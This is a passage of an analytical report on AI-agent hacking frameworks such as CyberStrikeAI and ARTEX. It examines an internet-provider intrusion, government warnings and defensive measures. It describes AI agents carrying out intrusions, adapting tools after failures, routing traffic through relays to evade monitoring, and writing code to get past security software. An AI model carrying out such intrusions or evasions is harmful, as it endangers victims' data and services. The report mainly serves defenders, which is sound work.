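Microsoft, quoted in Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026), says that the attacker's data collection, spread to other servers and work on the relay overlapped. Some steps still had to wait for others. For example, the attacker needed a password to query the database and control of a suitable server to build a relay. But once the password worked, the attacker could collect data while looking for more servers. One person would have had to switch between these jobs, while several people or agents could have done them at the same time.

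Defenders cut off the attacker's access a few hours after the first recovered contact with the console.

### Changes after failed attempts

Many of the attacker's attempts failed. When a database login did not work, the attacker tried another account, a different name for the database service or a new network route. The attacker also repaired tools during the intrusion, including a program that had trouble reading lists of machines because capitalization and spacing varied.

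Another program checked for Oracle database services. After a failed attempt, the attacker changed how the program handled network messages, gave the other machine slightly longer to answer and ran it again. The Hacker News also describes a custom program for communicating with network equipment, which the attacker first tested against a simulated reply. A local test can reveal mistakes without sending suspicious traffic across the network.

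An agent typically works this way, but programmers do too, so the corrections do not prove that an agent made them. The speed is better evidence, especially because the other jobs were continuing at the same time.

### What the logs can establish

Microsoft had telemetry (security software's records of activity on a machine) from the hacked servers. It confirms the commands, the programs that ran, file changes, database queries and some network events, according to Nexo Causal's *Microsoft descreve invasão a provedor de internet com apoio de IA* (2026), an article on a Brazilian digital forensics website. The order of events is therefore well supported.

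The hacked servers communicated with an internet address that hosted a CyberStrikeAI console, which connects the attacker to the framework. Microsoft cautions that this does not show how the operator and the AI divided the work. A person could have used CyberStrikeAI to direct the hacked machines without using its AI agents.

News reports have filled this gap differently. Decipher writes that an agent adjusted the program that checked for Oracle services, and that the operation set up the relay "autonomously". Antipov says the operators changed the program. Both articles are based on Microsoft's analysis, and the published evidence doesn't show which is right.

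The speed and the overlapping jobs point to an agent, as do the labeled batches of commands and consistent task names that ThreatRoundup mentions. Software that gives tasks to several agents needs such labels to match each result with its task. A person typing commands has less reason to add them, but an ordinary script could add them too.

A person must have set up the console, and probably chose the provider and the goal. The early focus on the database would fit an instruction to get subscriber data, but an agent with a more general goal might also have gone to it after reading the application's files. Someone could also have intervened later, perhaps to say which subscriber details to combine, without leaving any sign on the provider's servers.

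Microsoft concludes that AI sped up the cycle of failure and correction, but does not consider it proven that the whole attack was autonomous. The CyberStrikeAI console's records would probably show whether it was, as VAPOR PANDA's transcripts did for CrowdStrike, but the operator has since replaced the console and may have deleted them.

### Before the first recovered command

Microsoft says its timings "cover observed activity only, not any preparation before the first event". ThreatRoundup omits this qualification when it reports that the attackers went "from first foothold to customer data in minutes". The first command that investigators recovered may not have been the first that the attackers ran.

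The provider had built the application itself, so the weakness that let it run commands was probably not on a public list of known flaws. Someone had to discover it, which might have taken an agent ten minutes or a person several weeks. The attacker could also have bought the access from someone else.

Earlier visits might explain why the attacker went so directly to the database code. If so, the seven minutes partly measure how quickly the attacker carried out a plan. But the preparation cannot have been complete, because an attacker who knew the network well would not have needed to try so many accounts and routes.

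### What the provider could have noticed

| Time after the first recovered command | What the attacker did | What a defender could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Ran commands through the web application | The application opening a command shell |
| First seven minutes | Read files containing database settings and passwords | Commands reading files that normally only the application uses |
| About seven minutes | Began querying subscriber records | Unusual queries that counted records or combined tables |
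| By 13 minutes | Put web shells on three servers | New script files, after test requests from a neighbouring server |
| Not published | Tried other logins and built the relay | Failed logins, failed outbound connections and a server forwarding its neighbours' traffic |

The earliest sign, a web application suddenly opening a command shell, was also one of the clearest. Such behaviour deserves attention whether a person or an agent is responsible, and a defender could recognise the problem without knowing anything about CyberStrikeAI.

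A security team would still have had only seven minutes to see the alert, decide that it was real and disconnect the server. Few teams could reliably do that by hand. Software could disconnect the server automatically, but a false alarm would then cut the provider's customers off from a working application.

The subscriber queries were harder to recognise because they came from the application's own code, on a server that normally contacted the database. A rule that flagged only connections from unfamiliar machines would probably have missed them. The failed logins may have been easier to spot, but it is unclear how many came before the first successful query.

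The relay created a similar blind spot. Antipov points out that a defender who watches only a suspicious program's direct connections to the internet will miss traffic that leaves through a neighbouring server. The provider could have seen the failed connections first, and then a server that had started forwarding traffic from other machines. The attacker already controlled several servers by then, so the warning would have helped more to limit the damage than to protect the first records.

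### The attacker's move to ARTEX

According to The Hacker News, the operator replaced the CyberStrikeAI console with Hounded, a modified version of ARTEX, during the month before Microsoft's report. The operator therefore began running Hounded on this server weeks after Autumn-27 withdrew the original ARTEX code.

This is more direct evidence about the withdrawal than a count of consoles, because Microsoft had already linked the server's operator to a break-in. But it is only one case, and the operator might have saved a copy before 8 October. If so, removing every fork afterwards would have made no difference.

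The operator's reason for switching is unknown. ThreatBook's withdrawal of CyberStrikeAI on 26 November would not have stopped this copy, and the operator may have switched before then. Microsoft says the Hounded console does not by itself connect this operator with other ARTEX attacks.

### Seven similar intrusions

Microsoft found similar task names and command styles in seven other intrusions, where the attackers also made changes quickly after failures. The victims were a government body, a telecommunications and payments company, a national rail operator, a university, a business school, a hosting provider and a retailer.

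According to Nexo Causal's article, Microsoft could not identify the AI tool used in the seven cases, found no shared infrastructure between them and cannot tell whether one operator was responsible. Different people could produce similar commands because they use the same framework or language model. The article's headline goes further than these findings and presents the targets as additional victims of the attack on the internet provider.

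The clearest sign of AI in these cases comes from the telecommunications company, where the attacker repeatedly corrected a custom database program. The corrections may be good evidence that a model was helping to write code, but they do not show that the attacker used CyberStrikeAI, since a general programming assistant can also repair a program after an error.

### Whether the frameworks are "key" tools

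Decipher introduces its report on the case by claiming that attackers have adopted frameworks such as ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI "as key tools in their operations". The six groups Microsoft has named and Kaspersky's case are good evidence that attackers have adopted such frameworks.

Calling the frameworks "key" is a stronger claim. It could mean that a large share of attackers depend on them, or that attacks would achieve much less without them. A single intrusion cannot establish the first, and this one is only limited evidence for the second. A competent person could have read the database password and used the upload function without AI. The framework may have made the work much faster, but nobody has shown how long this attacker would have needed without it.

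The ConnectWise case has the same limitation, since Microsoft says only that ARTEX accelerated it. The CyberStrikeAI operator's move to Hounded does suggest that they found AI frameworks useful enough to keep running one, and that CyberStrikeAI was replaceable.

Attackers also use agents that were not built for hacking. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) reports that an attacker working with Claude Code got into the administration pages of 429 websites and took records from four organisations.

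Attackers also still use conventional tools. *The global socket* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers who use GSocket, a remote-access tool, to stay connected to hacked Linux servers after the owners have repaired the original flaw. Maniath also worked on the report about the internet provider, which came out three weeks later. Attackers can use both kinds of tool together, so finding GSocket on a server does not rule out the use of an AI framework in the same attack.

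Judging whether AI frameworks help attackers in general would require a broad sample of intrusions from one period, including those with no sign of AI. Investigators would have to record which tools the attackers used and compare the results of attacks on similar victims. If attackers with frameworks reached data sooner or succeeded more often, that would be evidence that the frameworks helped. The comparison would also have to account for skill, because experienced attackers might be more or less likely to use frameworks.

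Investigators would also need a consistent way to recognise the frameworks. Microsoft could identify CyberStrikeAI at the internet provider because the attacker's console was visible, but it could not identify the tool in the seven similar cases. Counting only intrusions with a visible console would include one of these eight, while counting by behaviour might include them all, even if some of the attackers had used only a programming assistant.

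## Government warnings and advice to defenders

The FBI published an alert about ARTEX on 13 November 2026. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American government networks and essential services, followed with a warning, dated 30 November, about AI attack frameworks in general. Both agencies mainly recommend precautions that security staff have known for years. The precautions have to be in place before an attack begins, because some attackers reach their goal within minutes.

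### The FBI alert of 13 November

The FBI says attackers have used ARTEX against organisations in finance, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law, but it does not give the number of victims in each sector. It also says some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after they began targeting an organisation.

Much of the alert repeats findings by private companies. The FBI attributes both the three-hour figure and the ConnectWise attack to one outside source, most likely Microsoft, which reported both. It also took its figure of more than 1,600 exposed consoles from researchers. Greig credits Censys, although the number is closer to Check Point's 1,608 than to Censys's 1,465. The alert is therefore not an independent measurement of how fast ARTEX works or how far it has spread.

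The FBI wrote that the ConnectWise attack "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants, but Microsoft had reported only attempts to sign in. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the alert published on a Kansas news site six days later, has "attempted sign-ins to" instead. The FBI probably corrected its text, but news outlets had already reported the stronger claim.

*FBI Warns Hackers Are Weaponizing ARTEX AI Framework to Launch Autonomous Cyberattacks* (Eswar, 2026) summarises the FBI's advice to organisations. They should list all their internet-facing systems, including minor ones, and restrict who can reach the pages that control their cloud services. They should also limit the permissions that staff can grant to outside applications, and limit how quickly visitors can look up one record after another. Victims should save their sign-in records and other evidence, but should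 not delay urgent containment to do so.

The FBI alert lists stolen passwords, suppliers' credentials and trusted links between companies as ways for attackers to get in, but it lists more ways that use flaws in websites and other software. Todd, in *FBI ARTEX Alert*, is therefore half right to read the alert as a warning that attackers are logging in rather than breaking in.

The FBI widened its warning on 5 December. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026) describes ARTEX as one example of a shift toward largely automated attacks. Its advice on telling ARTEX from other frameworks draws on FBI investigations and victims' reports, so it is more first-hand than much of the November alert. Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau names neither the attackers nor the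 agencies they targeted. She also explains that the FBI writes "super intelligence" for AI because of an executive order. The phrase does not mean that the bureau considers the agents unusually capable.

### CISA's central judgement

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) covers ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI. By November, the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks. The victims included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators.

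CISA's main conclusion is that attackers using the frameworks rely on the same techniques and target the same weaknesses as before, but work faster and on a larger scale. This lets them target more organisations and try more paths into each one.

The number of paths matters because organisations have always left some weaknesses unrepaired. Suppose a company has left 200 minor faults in its systems, relying on attackers not having time to test them all. A human attacker might test the ten most promising and leave, while agents can test all 200 and check whether any become dangerous in combination.

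Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reached much the same view a week earlier. It wrote in a post that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It also found that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

CISA's judgement has at least one possible exception. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had apparently used Cairn to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, while breaking into universities in Asia, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. Human hackers already find such flaws, but if agents could find them easily and often, attackers would no longer be limited to the same weaknesses as before, and faster patching would not help against flaws that had no patch. CISA's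 judgement is well supported for most attacks up to November, but less certain for attacks that use better models.

### How much weight the CISA alert can bear

CISA does not name a victim, date an intrusion, publish indicators or explain how it recognised the frameworks. A spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. "Numerous" could mean a dozen incidents or several hundred, and some may have been failed attempts.

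*AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, a nonprofit that runs university entrance exams, have been linked to such frameworks. CISA's alert confirms none of the three. The agency may have good reasons to protect victims and investigations, but outsiders cannot check its account.

The alert is still good evidence that attackers have used these frameworks against American governments, because CISA itself responded to the incidents. It cannot show how much damage the attackers did, what share of all intrusions involved a framework, or how often that framework was ARTEX.

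Other governments' warnings add some support. Otto reports that Switzerland confirmed its first attacks assisted by an AI agent, which affected at least two sectors. Italy's cybersecurity agency described a system of six agents, one of which assigned tasks to the others and reviewed the results. The system had compromised large numbers of machines within hours, and some agents wrote malicious code during the attack to get past security software.

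The government warnings are not entirely independent, however. Canada's cyber agency contributed to CISA's alert, and CISA refers readers to the British and Canadian warnings and to posts by Google and Microsoft. Canadian officials also described attackers who gained privileged access in under three hours. They said they had dealt with such incidents themselves, so their account could be a second source for the FBI's figure, unless both were describing the same campaign.

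The Italian agency believes that the frameworks give less experienced attackers a reach they rarely had before. The frameworks are free, but Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that criminals still have to learn how to run them. On Russian-language forums, some are asking for tutors and offering to work for nothing in return for training. Gray expects a bigger change if someone sells access to a framework that is already set up.

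### Why lists of indicators age quickly

The Hacker News argues that lists of indicators for ARTEX fall "a fork behind", meaning that they lag behind the newest modified copies of the code. Security teams usually ask for such lists when a new attack tool makes the news, so that they can load them into their firewalls.

File hashes and internet addresses are common indicators, but both have weaknesses. A file hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different hash. A hash of ARTEX would also find nothing on a victim's computers, because the program is not there. Attackers can change internet addresses almost as easily as files. ReversingLabs found that agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes, and half of the consoles Intezer counted were reachable for less than eight days.

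The FBI's December notice includes 102 IP addresses (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). About 4,200 ARTEX consoles were online in the last week of Intezer's data, so even if every address in the notice had belonged to one of those consoles, the list would have covered only about 2% of them.

Blocking old addresses can also cause harm, because a hosting company may give an attacker's former address to an ordinary business. A firewall that still blocks the address will then shut out that business's staff and customers. The FBI therefore advises organisations to check each address against other evidence before blocking it.

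The lists are still useful for searching old logs. The FBI's notice also includes signs more specific to ARTEX, such as the word "artex" in file names and browser labels. But attackers can change the labels, and some use words such as "authorized" to make their traffic look like a permitted test, so a security team that trusted the labels would let the traffic through.

### Behaviour that carries over between forks

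A fork's maintainer can rename files in a few minutes, but the program still has to survey the target, try to break in and keep its access. Defenders can watch for the activity these steps produce, whichever framework is responsible.

CISA advises defenders to watch for large numbers of actions in a short time and for security tools that suddenly stop running. The FBI also advises watching for requests that are quickly changed after they fail and for newly found passwords that are used immediately. Arete, a company that investigates break-ins, has seen ARTEX create accounts rapidly and probe the same services repeatedly, which may give defenders an early warning.

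A series of logins at exact one-second intervals almost certainly comes from software, because people do not type passwords that regularly. Attackers can easily add random pauses, so this will probably be the first of these signs to disappear.

**Applications that grant themselves new credentials.** An intruder who controls a cloud application can add a second key to it, as Storm-0940 may have done at some ConnectWise customers, and keep using that key after the owner replaces the first. Self-granted credentials should remain a useful warning sign for longer than regular timing, because they give the attacker a way back in. They are also much rarer in ordinary work than bursts of traffic.

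**Unusual outbound connections.** It is suspicious when a database server that normally contacts two other machines starts sending data to an unfamiliar address abroad. Attackers can get around a simple check for this by using a relay like the one at the internet provider, so defenders also need to watch connections inside the network.

The FBI also suggests looking for unexpected traffic to companies that provide language models. This check will miss many attacks, because the traffic normally comes from the ARTEX operator's own server. It could catch an agent running inside the victim's network, but it would also flag employees who use chatbots. Eswar's summary therefore recommends investigating such traffic together with other suspicious activity.

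The NCSC considers the frameworks noisy and easy to detect for now, but warns that this may change if developers start to value stealth. Slower agents would be harder to notice, but they would also give defenders more time to find them.

### Seven measures and what they interrupt

CISA groups its advice under exposure, detection and response, and does not rank the measures by effect. The table lists measures that can prevent an intrusion first, then those that limit one already under way.

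| Measure | Stage of attack it interrupts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer systems facing the internet | Survey of the target and first entry | Customers still need to reach some services |
| Faster patching | First entry through known flaws | Unknown flaws, and old systems that get no updates |
| Phishing-resistant login | Entry with a guessed or stolen password | Credentials that belong to programs |
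| Least privilege | Widening of access after entry | Data that the hacked account needs for its work |
| Segmentation | Movement to other machines | Theft from the first machine |
| Protected logs | None directly, but they help defenders notice and reconstruct every stage | Alerts that nobody reads |
| Rehearsed response | Whatever the attacker has not yet done | Theft that happens before the alarm |

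Taking a system off the internet comes first because it protects against both software flaws and stolen passwords. It would have stopped the attacker in Japan who entered an exposed server with its default login. But taking a public website offline also stops people from using it, as an attack could. The Straits Times' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026) reports that Canada's government found unauthorised activity on its networks and warned that some public web pages might go offline while it applied security patches.

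Patching closes the known flaws that agents can check for quickly. Some old systems no longer receive updates, and the NCSC advises organisations to replace them or bring them back into support, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. If an organisation wrote its own software, as with the internet provider's web application, its own programmers have to find and fix the flaws. The FBI recommends starting with flaws on a direct path to important systems, rather than simply working down a list sorted by severity. Agents can combine several minor flaws, so even those with low severity scores can be dangerous.

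A phishing-resistant login requires something like a physical security key that works only with the genuine website. An attacker cannot log in with a guessed password alone, and a fake login page cannot capture a response that works on the genuine one. This is a strong defence against the password guessing Storm-0940 tried, but it would not have protected the ConnectWise customers in the next stage of that campaign, because the group was using a backup application's credentials.

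The FBI advises replacing the permanent credentials that programs use with ones that expire quickly and allow only a specific task. Greig reports that Amazon described groups that used ARTEX to steal access to AI models, then used that access to search for more keys. A key that expired within an hour would be much less useful to them.

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access it needs. Segmentation divides a network so that a hacked machine cannot reach all the others. At the internet provider, a barrier between applications might have kept the attacker off the three neighbouring servers. It would not have protected the subscriber records, because the first application needed access to the database. A limit on how many records the application could request at once might have reduced the number stolen.

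CISA asks organisations to send their logs to a separate system, so that an intruder who controls a server cannot erase the record of what happened there. It also asks them to decide in advance who may disconnect which systems, and to practise disconnecting them. Otherwise, the person who sees the alarm may spend the first half hour looking for a manager to approve the disconnection.

Neither CISA's alert nor the NCSC statements in Martin's report include figures on how many intrusions each measure prevents. The NCSC wrote that best practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen, but this is an expert judgement made after the event and excludes attacks the agency did not see. Individual cases offer some evidence. Account lockouts ended almost all of Storm-0940's password guessing, and security software blocked ARTEX's attempts to reach central servers in one of the FBI's examples. Measuring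 how well a safeguard works would require comparing break-ins at similar organisations with and without it.

### False alarms and automatic response

Detecting attacks by behaviour produces false alarms because backups, software updates and monitoring programs also work in fast, regular bursts. If a company's harmless programs produce 10,000 such bursts a day and a detection rule wrongly flags one in a thousand, the security team gets ten false alarms a day, or about 3,650 a year. If the rule also flags two real intrusions that year, only about one alarm in 1,800 is genuine.

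Combining signs leaves far fewer alarms to investigate. If only one in a hundred of those false alarms also involves a new application credential, about 37 remain, plus the two intrusions if both did too. A team can investigate 39 alarms in a year. But the team would miss an attacker who never added a credential, and waiting for a second sign takes time.

The FBI also recommends that organisations run automated tests on their own networks, which would produce much the same activity as an attack. Without a reliable record of the time and source of each test, security staff would find it hard to tell real "authorized" labels from the attackers' labels.

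The FBI wants systems to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, with people reviewing the decision afterwards, to keep up with attacks as fast as the one on the internet provider. The NCSC is more cautious about automation. David Chismon, its technology chief for architecture, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* adds that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers but can still do much with it.

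These positions are compatible if the automatic action is simple. Software can suspend one account according to a fixed rule, without an AI agent deciding how to defend the whole network. Mistakes can also have more serious consequences for defenders than for attackers. An attacker's agent that tries the wrong password loses a second, while a defender's agent that isolates the wrong server may cut off access to a hospital's records. It therefore makes sense to automate actions that staff can quickly undo and leave riskier ones to a person with the authority to take them.

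### Who can follow the advice, and who profits from it

Small organisations may not have such a person on duty. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos describes an employee at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without stopping the water supply. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, another security company, says that a rural hospital may have a handful of IT staff and nobody watching alerts overnight. Both want the federal government to help pay for round-the-clock monitoring that several small operators can share.

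That would meet a need, but it would also create business for security companies. Most of the people Zurier quotes work for them. One, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, criticises the industry for "pitching AI tools as the sole antidote to AI-driven attacks". He recommends tighter control of passwords and administrator accounts, and his company sells products for this.

CISA's reading list also links to companies that sell security services or software, though CISA states that its links are not endorsements. Google Threat Intelligence Group's guidance on ARTEX appears below a button for contacting Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Darktrace, which sells software for detecting unusual behaviour, calls for responses at machine speed but also lists excessive automation and misplaced trust among the risks.

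Incident-response firms told Reuters that they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, according to Greig. These firms benefit from alarm about breaches. Their figures also cover breaches of all kinds, so they do not measure the effect of AI frameworks. If the figures are accurate, higher demand may mean that small organisations wait longer for outside help after an attack.

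The FBI's Countershift programme, which Caputo (2026) reported in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* on 30 November, aims to help organisations prepare, respond faster and report intrusions. Thomas welcomed it but thought it had come late. If the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, he wants it to warn a fourth in time. If an attack takes minutes, even a same-day warning would come too late for the first victims, but it could help organisations the attacker had not yet reached.

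A small organisation can switch off websites it no longer uses and remove former employees' administrator accounts without waiting for such a warning. These steps don't require a new product or a night shift, and they leave an attacker's agents with less to find.
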